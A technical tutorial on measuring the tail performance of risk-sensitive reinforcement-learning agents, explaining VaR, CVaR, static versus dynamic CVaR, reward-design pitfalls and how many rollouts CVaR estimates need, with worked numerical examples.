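# Evaluating the tail performance of risk-sensitive reinforcement-learning agents

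## Risk-sensitive agents and the returns they are judged by

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game, a driving simulator or a model of a patient under treatment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly at random. Most algorithms look for behaviour that earns the most reward on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning looks for behaviour whose bad outcomes are less bad, which usually means accepting a somewhat lower average. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that gets faster on average by running a small risk of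 collision. An average over trips can favour that car because collisions are rare and the total time saved is large.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: given the current state, and sometimes the history that led to it, the policy fixes what the agent does next. A rollout is one complete episode played by a fixed, already trained policy. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ a little below 1:

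$$Z = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

Discounting affects the tail of the return distribution because it shrinks late losses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 enters the return at less than one per cent of its undiscounted size, so evaluators need to state whether they use discounted or undiscounted returns. Higher is better for both, and a disaster appears as a very low return.

Because the environment is partly random, the same policy earns different returns on different rollouts. The return distribution lists the possible returns with their probabilities. Take two policies for the same task:

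- SHORTCUT returns 10, except that with probability 0.001 it returns −990.
- DETOUR always returns 8.

The mean return of SHORTCUT is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−990) = 9, and that of DETOUR is 8. A risk-neutral agent, meaning one trained to maximise the mean return, should therefore learn SHORTCUT. Someone who wants to avoid the −990 return would prefer an agent that learns DETOUR.

Training is also random. A training run is one training of an algorithm from scratch with its own random seed, and it produces one policy. Another run of the same algorithm can produce a noticeably different policy. This variation between runs is in addition to the variation in returns between rollouts of a single policy.

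### Value at risk, CVaR and distortion risk measures

To train an agent on its bad outcomes, someone has to turn the return distribution into a single number that depends on them. The tail level α is the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration, for example 0.1 for the worst tenth. Value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value $z$ for which the return has probability at least α of being $z$ or less:

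$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : \Pr(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\} .$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst α-fraction of outcomes, or equivalently the average of all the quantiles up to level α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du .$$

At α = 1 this is the mean, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

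*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which a plan returns −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of the −2 and 1 returns, so at α = 0.1 VaR is 1 and CVaR, the mean of that tenth, is (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7.

Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the mean of the returns at or below VaR. This is equivalent for continuous distributions but fails when a single return has positive probability, which is common when disasters are possible. At α = 0.05, the VaR of the same plan is still 1 and the simple formula still gives 0.7. But the worst 5% of outcomes includes the −2 and only four of the nine percentage points of 1s, so its true average is 0.4. Sign conventions also differ: for returns, the bad tail is the lower one and a higher CVaR is better, but some papers minimise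 the CVaR of a cost, where the bad tail is the upper one and a lower CVaR is better.

CVaR belongs to a larger family. A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of the return,

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du ,$$

with non-negative weights $w$ that integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. CVaR puts weight 1/α on every level up to α and none above it. Other members shift weight towards the bad end gradually, and some favour the good end, which makes for a risk-seeking agent. A risk-sensitive agent is one trained on a distortion risk measure or a similar objective in place of the mean.

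### How a distributional agent acts on its tail

For each state and action, an ordinary agent learns the mean return to expect from there on, while a distributional agent learns the distribution of that return. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network that takes a state and a level between 0 and 1 and outputs the predicted quantile at that level for every action. At level 0.1, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much per unit as one that is too low, so the prediction settles where about a tenth of the targets fall below it. Each target is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted prediction for the next state, so the agent can learn before an episode ends. To act on CVaR at level 0.1, the agent draws levels at random between 0 and 0.1 instead of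 between 0 and 1, averages the predicted quantiles at those levels for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws per decision.

One small change to the sampling turns a risk-neutral agent into a risk-averse one, and other distortion risk measures need only a different way of drawing the quantile levels. The effect on the tails of the agent's actual returns is less clear. The original experiments offer little evidence, because Dabney and colleagues reported average scores for their risk-sensitive agents on six Atari games. The risk-averse agents did better than the standard one on two of the games, and the more risk-averse of them did worse on two others.

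### Risk over the episode and risk at each step

An episode has many steps, and there are two natural ways to apply CVaR to it. Static CVaR is the CVaR of the whole episode's return: play the episode many times, add up the reward in each, average the worst α-fraction. Dynamic CVaR, also known as nested CVaR, applies the measure afresh at each step to the reward of that step plus the CVaR of what follows:

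$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[r_1 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[r_2 + \dots]]\big] .$$

Static CVaR is the more relevant measure in practice. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient who will have one knee replacement. Such a patient cares how the whole procedure may turn out. But static CVaR is awkward to optimise because the best next action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. An agent with a comfortable total can take a gamble that would be reckless for one close to the threshold, and a policy based only on the current state may be unable to account for this. Dynamic CVaR avoids the difficulty because some policy that ignores the past is always optimal for it, which suits the step-by-step methods that reinforcement learning relies on.

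Dynamic CVaR, however, need not describe the tail of anything a user will experience. It averages over the worst outcomes again at every step, so its pessimism compounds. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, optimising it means accepting a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. It can also be too optimistic. Suppose an episode leads with equal chance to a state with a certain loss of 40 or to a state with a loss of 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise no loss. At α = 0.1 the CVaR is −40 in the first state and −50 in the second, and applying CVaR again at the start gives −50. But the worst tenth of whole episodes contains all the losses of 100 and some of the losses of 40, and its average return is −55.

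### The standard action rule can optimise neither

The distributional agent described above falls between these two versions. Like the static version, it computes the CVaR of the full distribution of future returns, but it does so anew at every state rather than only at the start, always at the same α and ignoring what it has already earned. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this standard action rule can fail to optimize either objective. Their proof consists of two small counterexamples, worked through below with specific numbers and α = 0.1.

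In the first, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.01 and a gamble. The gamble leads to a bad state with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays 1. The bad state pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. Over the whole episode, the gamble therefore pays 0 with probability 0.04, and its static CVaR is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. Its dynamic CVaR is 0, because zeros fill the worst tenth of outcomes in the bad state, and the bad state fills the worst tenth as seen from the start. The sure 0.01 is therefore the better choice under dynamic CVaR. An agent using the standard rule gambles instead, because the rule compares full distributions, whose static CVaRs are 0.6 for the gamble and 0.01 for the sure payment.

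The second counterexample moves the choice into the bad state. An agent that arrives there can take a sure 0.01 or the same gamble between 0 and 1. The standard rule considers only returns from that state onward, and because the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all zeros, it selects the 0.01. The episode then returns 0.01 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, which gives a static CVaR of 0.01. Gambling in the bad state would have given 0.6. The agent's lack of memory does not explain this failure, because the better policy takes the same action every time it reaches the state and so needs no memory.

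Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, extended the point to distortion risk measures in general, apart from the mean and simple rescalings of it. In their example the agent twice chooses between a sure −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At α = 0.1 the standard rule settles for −5 both times, a certain −10. Gambling twice has a CVaR of 79. (Their table prints 7.9, which leaves out the division by α.)

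Where the rule falls short of the best static CVaR in these examples, it is too cautious. An experiment by Lim and Malik suggests that excess caution can do harm even in an agent built to avoid disasters. They trained agents on the Atari game Asterix for 30 million steps with three random seeds, then played 100 evaluation episodes with each resulting policy. The agents that used the standard rule to target the CVaR at α = 0.25 had more concentrated returns than the risk-neutral agents, but a lower mean and a lower CVaR. Three seeds on one game is thin evidence, and Lim and Malik allow that longer training might change the outcome. Keramati and colleagues, who used the same kind of rule, acknowledged that the policies it seeks are in general suboptimal but reported that they typically still reached a high CVaR. The rule therefore often works, but nobody can tell from the rule alone whether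 it has worked in a given case.

Most of the newer, better-founded methods give the agent a running record of the reward collected so far, which restores the information that static CVaR requires. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this for a broad class of objectives, and Muni and colleagues prove convergence for a version that rounds the running record to a grid. A proof that an algorithm converges in the limit does not establish how good a policy a particular training run has produced.

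Evidence about an agent's tail has to come from rollouts, not from its training objective or its own predicted quantiles. The network already outputs these quantiles, but they depend on its other predictions and can miss the very events being evaluated. In most of Lim and Malik's experiments, the networks represent 100 quantiles per action, the lowest at level 0.005. SHORTCUT's disaster has probability 0.001, which is below that level, so a network that had learned all 100 quantiles perfectly would predict a return of 10 at every one of them.

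### From a higher CVaR to fewer disasters

Evaluations of risk-sensitive agents mostly rely on one inference, seldom written out:

1. Training optimised a tail objective, such as CVaR at α = 0.1.
2. On test rollouts, the agent scored a higher estimated CVaR than a baseline, usually a risk-neutral agent.
3. Therefore the agent suffers fewer or milder rare disasters than the baseline.

Given Lim and Malik's result, the first line of argument gives almost no support to the conclusion. The conclusion therefore depends on the second, which needs five further premises to support it.

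- The statistic registers the disaster. Some statistics of the return stay the same, or barely move, when a rare disaster becomes more likely or more severe.
- The evaluators drew enough rollouts. A hundred rollouts of SHORTCUT will most likely show a hundred returns of 10, and on that sample SHORTCUT looks better than DETOUR by any measure of the tail.
- The comparison is fair. Both agents need the same test conditions and comparable training and tuning, and each algorithm needs enough training runs that one lucky policy does not decide the result.
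- The environment contains avoidable disasters. If nothing terrible can happen, or if it happens equally often whatever the agent does, a higher CVaR reflects differences among ordinary bad outcomes. A task that offers SHORTCUT but no DETOUR cannot reveal an agent that would have taken the detour.
- Nobody selected the report. An author who tries several tail levels, environments and saved versions of the agent, and prints the combination in which the risk-sensitive agent wins, can produce a higher CVaR from noise.

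## What each tail statistic reveals and misses

Anyone who knows a policy's true return distribution can calculate all its statistics exactly, without rollouts. For SHORTCUT and DETOUR, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. A third policy for the same task, BUMPY, helps show how the statistics differ. It returns −2 with probability 0.09 and 10 otherwise, so it fails often but mildly. In the table, "catastrophe" means the −990 return.

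| True value | SHORTCUT | DETOUR | BUMPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 8 | 8.92 |
| Variance | 999 | 0 | 11.8 |
| VaR at 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| VaR at 0.01 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | 8 | −0.8 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | −90 | 8 | −2 |
| CVaR at 0.001 | −990 | 8 | −2 |
| Catastrophe probability | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst possible return | −990 | 8 | −2 |

DETOUR always returns 8, so its mean, VaR and CVaR are all 8. SHORTCUT has a higher mean than DETOUR and a higher VaR at 0.1 and 0.01, but a lower CVaR. SHORTCUT also has a higher mean than BUMPY, a higher VaR at 0.01 and even a higher CVaR at 0.1, although only SHORTCUT can end in disaster.

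### Mean and variance

The mean weights every outcome by its probability. SHORTCUT's disaster subtracts 1,000 points and has probability 0.001, so it lowers the mean by one point. A policy that earned exactly 9 in every episode would have the same mean and no disasters.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze in which reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one. The shortest route crosses a zone where, with probability 0.2, a guard deducts a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The deduction averages 6.4 points over all crossings and about 76 over the worst 5%. The shortest route has the best mean return, but a longer route around the zone has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

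Variance measures spread around the mean in both directions, so it does not distinguish rare disasters from rare windfalls. SHORTCUT's variance of 999 comes almost entirely from its disastrous return of −990, but a policy that returns 8, except for a return of 1,008 with probability 0.001, has the same variance. Reporting the mean as well does not reveal the disaster, because a fair coin toss between about 40.6 and −22.6 has the same mean and variance as SHORTCUT but a far milder worst return.

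Some methods penalise the mean with a multiple of the variance, which can go wrong even in very simple cases. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares the costs of two robot controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance. The second costs 2 where the first costs 1 and is otherwise identical. Mean cost plus variance is 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so an engineer who minimises that sum chooses the second, even though it sometimes costs more than the first and never costs less. The choice also depends on the units because, as Gagne and Dayan point out, variance changes non-linearly with them. Converting euros to cents multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so the same weighting can select a different policy.

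### Value at risk

VaR at level α does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are. If the disaster is the worst outcome and has a probability below α, VaR is an ordinary return, and making the disaster a thousand times worse does not change the VaR. SHORTCUT's VaR is 10 at every level above 0.001.

In an extreme example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the VaR of the cost is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks slightly safer.

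VaR can also miss differences in measured returns that CVaR shows. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to imitate an expert policy on simulated robot tasks, using a standard method and a risk-averse version of it, and computed VaR and CVaR from 50 episodes per policy. On the walking task, with costs converted to returns, VaR at 0.1 was 5,403 for the expert, 5,314 for the standard imitator and 5,404 for the risk-averse one. The CVaRs were 2,311, 3,359 and 3,940. The VaRs are therefore within 2% of one another, while the expert's CVaR is 41% below the risk-averse imitator's. The worst tenth of 50 episodes is only five episodes, so the sizes of the CVaR gaps are uncertain.

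VaR also lacks subadditivity, the property that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. The chance of at least one disaster in ten independent rollouts of SHORTCUT is 0.00996, just under 0.01, so the VaR of the total return at level 0.01 is 100. With eleven rollouts, the chance rises to 0.01095 and the VaR drops to −890. An operator who relied on VaR would approve each of the eleven trips separately but reject them as a group. CVaR is subadditive. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

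### CVaR, dilution and ties at the cutoff

Both the frequency and the severity of a disaster can affect CVaR. Suppose a policy normally returns $x$ and, with probability $p$ below α, has a disaster that costs $D$ points. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = x - \frac{p}{\alpha}\,D .$$

For SHORTCUT, $x$ is 10 and $D$ is 1,000. At α = 0.1, the factor $p/\alpha$ is 0.01, so CVaR is 10 − 10 = 0. At α = 0.01, the factor is 0.1, so CVaR is 10 − 100 = −90.

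The factor $p/\alpha$ is the share of the tail that the disaster occupies. In SHORTCUT's worst tenth, 99% of the returns are good returns of 10, which dilute the disaster's effect on CVaR. BUMPY's failures are mild, but they make up 90% of its worst tenth, which is enough to pull its CVaR down to −0.8, slightly below SHORTCUT's.

Lowering α removes the dilution, but once α is at or below $p$, the tail contains only disasters and CVaR no longer depends on how often they happen. At α = 0.001, SHORTCUT has a CVaR of −990, and so would a policy that crashed in half its episodes.

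The calculation needs some care, because most of SHORTCUT's worst tenth comes from a return that also fills the other nine tenths. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give a small example of how to divide such a return at the cutoff. A policy returns 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88, and α is 0.1. The worst tenth contains all of the zeros, which leaves room for 0.06 of the 0.08 probability at 0.5. CVaR is therefore

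$$\frac{0.04 \times 0 + 0.06 \times 0.5}{0.1} = 0.3 .$$

An equivalent formula starts from VaR and subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) - Z)_+\big],$$

where $(y)_+$ is $y$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Here VaR is 0.5 and the average shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, which again gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

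The simpler definition, the mean of all returns at or below VaR, which Greenberg and colleagues use, gives 0.33 here, a small error. It fails on SHORTCUT, where VaR at 0.1 is 10 and no return exceeds 10, so the "tail average" is the plain mean of 9, higher than DETOUR's 8. Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR gives −990, which is too low. The correct value, 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−990) = 0, is a weighted average of the returns at VaR and those below it. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) attributes this weighted average to Rockafellar and Uryasev, who proposed it for distributions with jumps.

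*Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* traces a disagreement over whether CVaR is coherent to theorists using different definitions of it. A risk measure is coherent if it is subadditive and responds sensibly when all returns get worse, shift by a constant or are rescaled. The weighted average of VaR and the average strictly beyond VaR is coherent, although neither is coherent alone.

VaR also depends on which value is chosen when several qualify as the α-quantile, but CVaR does not. Some papers, including *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), take the largest such value instead of the smallest. At α = 0.001 exactly, SHORTCUT's VaR is −990 if the smallest is used and 10 if the largest is used. The shortfall formula gives a CVaR of −990 with either. CVaR is the maximum of $t - \mathbb{E}[(t-Z)_+]/\alpha$ over all thresholds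 $t$. This form does not require a continuous distribution, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes for the mirror-image case of losses.

### When CVaR ranks policies exactly as the mean does

In many tasks a good agent earns full marks in nearly every episode and fails rarely. CVaR then contains less new information than it appears to. Proposition 2 of Bourigault and colleagues makes this exact. Let $x^\star$ be the maximum possible return in the task, and suppose that a policy's chance of returning anything less than $x^\star$ is below α. Then

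$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean} - (1-\alpha)\,x^\star}{\alpha} .$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. The mean is the average of all the quantiles of the return, from level 0 to level 1.
2. The quantiles up to level α contribute α × CVaR to that average, by the definition of CVaR.
3. Returns below $x^\star$ take up less than α of the probability, so every quantile above level α equals $x^\star$. These quantiles contribute (1 − α) × $x^\star$.
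4. The mean is therefore α × CVaR + (1 − α) × $x^\star$, and solving for CVaR gives the formula.

SHORTCUT meets the condition with $x^\star$ = 10. At α = 0.1 the formula gives (9 − 9) / 0.1 = 0, and at α = 0.01 it gives (9 − 9.9) / 0.01 = −90, as in the table.

If two policies both meet the condition with the same α and the same $x^\star$, the difference between their CVaRs is the difference between their means divided by α, so the mean and CVaR must rank them in the same order. SHORTCUT and BUMPY are such a pair at α = 0.1, since BUMPY falls short of 10 with probability 0.09. SHORTCUT's mean is higher by 0.08 and its CVaR by 0.8. At α = 0.01, BUMPY no longer meets the condition, and the CVaR ranking reverses.

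DETOUR never returns 10, so its chance of falling below $x^\star$ is 1, and the proposition does not apply to it at any α below 1. Putting its mean into the formula anyway gives (8 − 9) / 0.1 = −10, when its CVaR is 8. The formula correctly gives 8 if 8 is treated as DETOUR's own maximum, but the argument about rankings then fails because the two policies no longer share an $x^\star$. Because the proposition does not cover DETOUR, CVaR can rank it above SHORTCUT when the mean ranks it below. DETOUR gives up two points in every episode for safety, and CVaR counts that loss once, whereas it multiplies SHORTCUT's average shortfall by 1/α.

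Therefore, if every agent on a benchmark normally earns the maximum return and failures are rarer than α, the mean and CVaR give the same comparison between agents. In that case, a risk-neutral agent already has every incentive to remove the failures. CVaR can disagree with the mean when safer behavior lowers returns in ordinary episodes, or when at least one of the policies fails more often than α. Bourigault and colleagues use the proposition to judge when Tail-Influence Sampling, their method for dividing a simulation budget, needs to target the tail specifically.

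When the return records only success (1) or failure (0), CVaR is (α − $p$)/α if the failure probability $p$ is below α, and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, a policy that fails 2% of the time scores 0.8, while policies that fail 10% and 60% of the time both score 0. CVaR also doesn't measure the severity of failures in this case, because a slightly wrong answer and a wildly wrong one both count as 0.

### Catastrophe probability and the worst return

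The catastrophe probability is the easiest of these statistics to explain to someone outside the field, because they don't need to know what a point of reward is worth. It is one in a thousand episodes for SHORTCUT and zero for DETOUR.

The difficulty with a catastrophe rate is defining the catastrophe. A collision rate counts a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian once each, and an agent that repeatedly misses other cars by centimetres has the same rate as one that keeps its distance. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that no existing standard defines safety in a form that designers of driving rewards could use, and that the published rewards weight collisions differently, some by what the car hit and some by its speed at the time. Evaluators who count catastrophes have to make the same decisions. Majumdar and Pavone's assessment of chance constraints,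 which cap the probability that a cost exceeds some threshold, also applies to catastrophe rates. Chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but they don't account for how far a cost exceeds the threshold. A catastrophe rate also leaves out everything except the event, so a car that stays parked has a perfect collision rate.

The worst possible return has the opposite defect, since it reflects severity but ignores probability. SHORTCUT's would still be −990 if the disaster happened once in a billion episodes. On a public road, almost any policy has some conceivable fatal crash, so the worst case hardly distinguishes one policy from another. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. Papers can report only the worst observed return, which depends on the number of episodes run as well as the policy. Running more episodes can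 lower it but never raise it.

### Choosing α

A small change in α can reverse the ranking of two policies by CVaR. SHORTCUT has a higher CVaR than BUMPY at every level between 1/12 (about 0.083) and 1, and a lower one at every level below 1/12. An author could therefore name either policy as the safer one by choosing between α = 0.1 and α = 0.08. Both values seem reasonable, so evaluators should fix α before seeing any test results.

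The natural way to choose α is by the frequency of the events that matter. In a driving task of Greenberg and colleagues, the agent follows a car that chooses an action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time. About 3.9% of episodes therefore contain at least one emergency stop. Greenberg and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the tail is small enough to consist entirely of such episodes. At α = 0.1, more than half of the tail would have to come from episodes without an emergency stop. But a smaller α makes the estimate noisier, because fewer rollouts fall into the tail.

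Often nobody knows in advance how rare the disaster is. Reporting CVaR at several levels helps, partly because the way CVaR changes between levels is informative. At α = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, SHORTCUT's CVaR lies 10, 100 and 1,000 points below its ordinary return of 10. A disaster rarer than all of the levels produces this pattern, in which the shortfall grows tenfold whenever α shrinks tenfold. BUMPY's shortfalls at the same levels are 10.8, 12 and 12, which indicates that its failures are common and limited in size.

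Even with CVaR at three levels, readers have to infer how often the catastrophe happens and how severe it is. Evaluators can report both directly. SHORTCUT's catastrophe has probability 0.001, and the average return when it occurs is −990. From these two numbers and the ordinary return of 10, a reader can calculate SHORTCUT's CVaR at any level. A single CVaR isn't enough to recover the rate and severity, since a catastrophe with probability 0.01 and an average return of −90 would also give a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1.

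### CVaR as the headline number

An abstract or a league table usually has room for one number, and CVaR has a good claim to be that number. Unlike VaR it responds to severity, unlike variance it ignores good luck, and unlike the worst case it takes account of probability. It is usually also what the agent's training was meant to improve. (Some evaluators take the CVaR of scores across training runs, which measures the reliability of the algorithm and not the tail of any one policy.)

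Majumdar and Pavone argue more formally, from six axioms that a sensible measure of risk should satisfy. These include subadditivity and the rule that a policy doing worse in every circumstance must count as riskier. The measures that satisfy all six are the risk-averse distortion risk measures, with the mean as a limiting case, and each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. If one policy has a higher CVaR than another at every level, every measure in this family therefore ranks it higher. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the axioms are less compelling for low-level control. A humanoid robot's posture and gaze direction, for instance, are not separate ventures over which anyone could spread risk.

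Dilution is the more familiar objection. At α = 0.1, a commonly used level, SHORTCUT outscores BUMPY, and few people choosing a surgical robot would agree with that ranking. Lowering α fixes this in principle, but only for evaluators who have some idea of $p$ and can run enough rollouts. A disaster much rarer than the smallest α they can feasibly use will still be diluted.

The other objection is that whoever wrote the reward function chose the number −990 rather than measuring it. If they had chosen −90 for the same crash, SHORTCUT's CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 9 and it would beat DETOUR, even though the cars would crash just as often and as hard. SHORTCUT outscores DETOUR whenever a crash lowers the return by less than 2,000 × α points, which is 200 points at α = 0.1 and 20 points at α = 0.01. The claim that a policy is safer can therefore depend on a constant that someone picked to make training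 run smoothly.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends a check that exposes such constants. The designer works out the crash probability at which the reward function makes two options equally good, and compares it with the risk that people would accept. With the crash at −990, the means of SHORTCUT and DETOUR would be equal if SHORTCUT crashed once in 500 trips. Their CVaRs would be equal at one crash in 5,000 trips for α = 0.1 and one in 50,000 for α = 0.01. This check is one of the paper's first three, and most of the reward functions in 19 publications on learning to drive failed the tests in those three.

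Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 publications added rewards for behaviour that merely tends to go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. If trips are ranked by a return that includes these rewards, the worst tenth may include some in which the car did nothing worse than drift within its lane. They advise reporting the true return separately from the added rewards, and an evaluator should compute CVaR on the true return.

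Defenders of CVaR can fairly answer that the mean depends on the same constant, and they can ask for better units. Majumdar and Pavone require costs in money, and Knox and colleagues propose a currency as the unit of driving rewards. Putting a price on a death is contentious, but it gives critics something definite to dispute, unlike −990. For losses with real prices, such as inventory losses or repair bills, CVaR at a level fixed in advance is the best single number. When the disaster is one yes-or-no event with an invented penalty, evaluations should put the catastrophe probability first and CVaR second.

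## How many rollouts a CVaR estimate needs

All the figures so far for SHORTCUT, DETOUR and BUMPY came from their known return distributions. A trained agent's return distribution is unknown, so evaluators run n rollouts and estimate its CVaR from the returns. More rollouts make the estimate less noisy and the sample less likely to miss the disaster. For agents like SHORTCUT, the risk of missing the disaster usually determines how many rollouts an evaluation needs.

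### From a list of returns to an estimate

The standard estimator treats the n returns as though they were the whole distribution, each with probability 1/n:

1. Sort the returns from worst to best.
2. Work out αn, the number of rollouts that make up the worst α-fraction.
3. Add up that many returns from the bad end of the list. If αn is not a whole number, count the last return only for the leftover fraction.
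4. Divide the total by αn.

Suppose 25 rollouts of BUMPY contain two failures of −2 and 23 returns of 10. At α = 0.1, αn is 2.5, so the tail consists of both failures and half of one return of 10. The estimate is (−2 − 2 + 5) / 2.5 = 0.4, while the true CVaR is −0.8. Rounding αn down to 2 would give an estimate of −2, and rounding it up to 3 would give 2.

The same number comes out of the sample version of the maximum formula for CVaR, which involves no sorting:

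$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \max_q \Big\{\, q - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q - X_i)_+ \Big\},$$

where $X_i$ is the return of rollout $i$. Raising $q$ by a point adds a point to the first term. It also increases the second by the fraction of returns below $q$, divided by α. The expression therefore rises until a fraction α of the returns lies below $q$, and falls after that. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) includes a proof that the sample VaR, which is the αn-th lowest return with αn rounded up, attains the maximum. For the BUMPY sample this is the third-lowest return, 10. The average shortfall below 10 is 24/25 = 0.96, and 10 − 0.96/0.1 is again 0.4.

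### The standard error

Let $q$ now be the true VaR and $C$ the true CVaR. The sample VaR will differ from $q$, but this hardly affects the estimate, because the expression in braces is flat near its maximum. For smooth return distributions, an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $q$ changes the estimate only by something of order $1/n$. In large samples the estimate therefore behaves like $q$ minus the average shortfall divided by α, with $q$ held fixed, and its variance is

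$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big((q-X)_+\big)}{\alpha^2 n} .$$

The shortfall is zero outside the worst α-fraction of outcomes, and inside it the shortfall averages $q - C$. If $T$ is the variance of the returns inside that fraction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-X)_+\big] = \alpha(q-C), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(q-X)_+^2\big] = \alpha\big(T + (q-C)^2\big).$$

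Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance of the shortfall, and dividing by $\alpha^2 n$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{T + (1-\alpha)(q-C)^2}{\alpha n} .$$

The term $T$ comes from variation among the tail returns, and the other term comes from variation in how many bad rollouts a sample contains. The denominator αn is the expected number of rollouts in the tail, so if the numerator stayed the same, moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 would take ten times as many rollouts for the same precision.

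The numerator usually changes with α too. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation 1, $q$ is −1.282 and $C$ is −1.755 at α = 0.1. $T$ is 0.169, the whole numerator is 0.371, and the variance of the estimate is 3.71/n. The variance of the sample mean is 1/n, so CVaR needs about 3.7 times as many rollouts as the mean for the same standard error. At α = 0.01 the tail is narrower and the numerator drops to 0.211, but the multiple rises to 21. A standard error of 0.1 takes 100 rollouts for the mean, 371 for CVaR at 0.1 and about 2,100 for CVaR at 0.01.

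Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a confidence interval by assuming that the estimate is normally distributed. Gao and Wang (2011), in *Asymptotic behavior of the empirical conditional value-at-risk*, proved a Berry–Esseen bound for the CVaR estimate, which limits how far its distribution can be from normal at a given n. The normal approximation is good for returns without rare extremes but, as SHORTCUT will show, very poor for others.

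### The estimate is too high on average

The expression in braces has an expected value of $C$ when $q$ is the true VaR. The estimator takes the maximum over all $q$, which is never lower than the value at the true VaR and is usually a little higher. So on average, the estimate makes the agent look at least as safe as it is.

For 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, the worst two average −1.64 in expectation, which is 0.12 higher than the true CVaR of −1.755 at α = 0.1. This bias would go unnoticed in a single evaluation of this size, where the standard error is about 0.43. But averaging the CVaR estimates from 100 equally good saved versions of an agent, each with 20 rollouts, reduces the standard error to 0.043 and leaves the bias at 0.12, nearly three standard errors. Pooling the 2,000 returns and computing a single CVaR gives the same standard error with a bias of about 0.001,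 because for smooth distributions the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The bias also grows with the spread of the returns. An agent with ten times the standard deviation looks 1.2 points better than it is, instead of 0.12, so small samples favour the more erratic of two agents.

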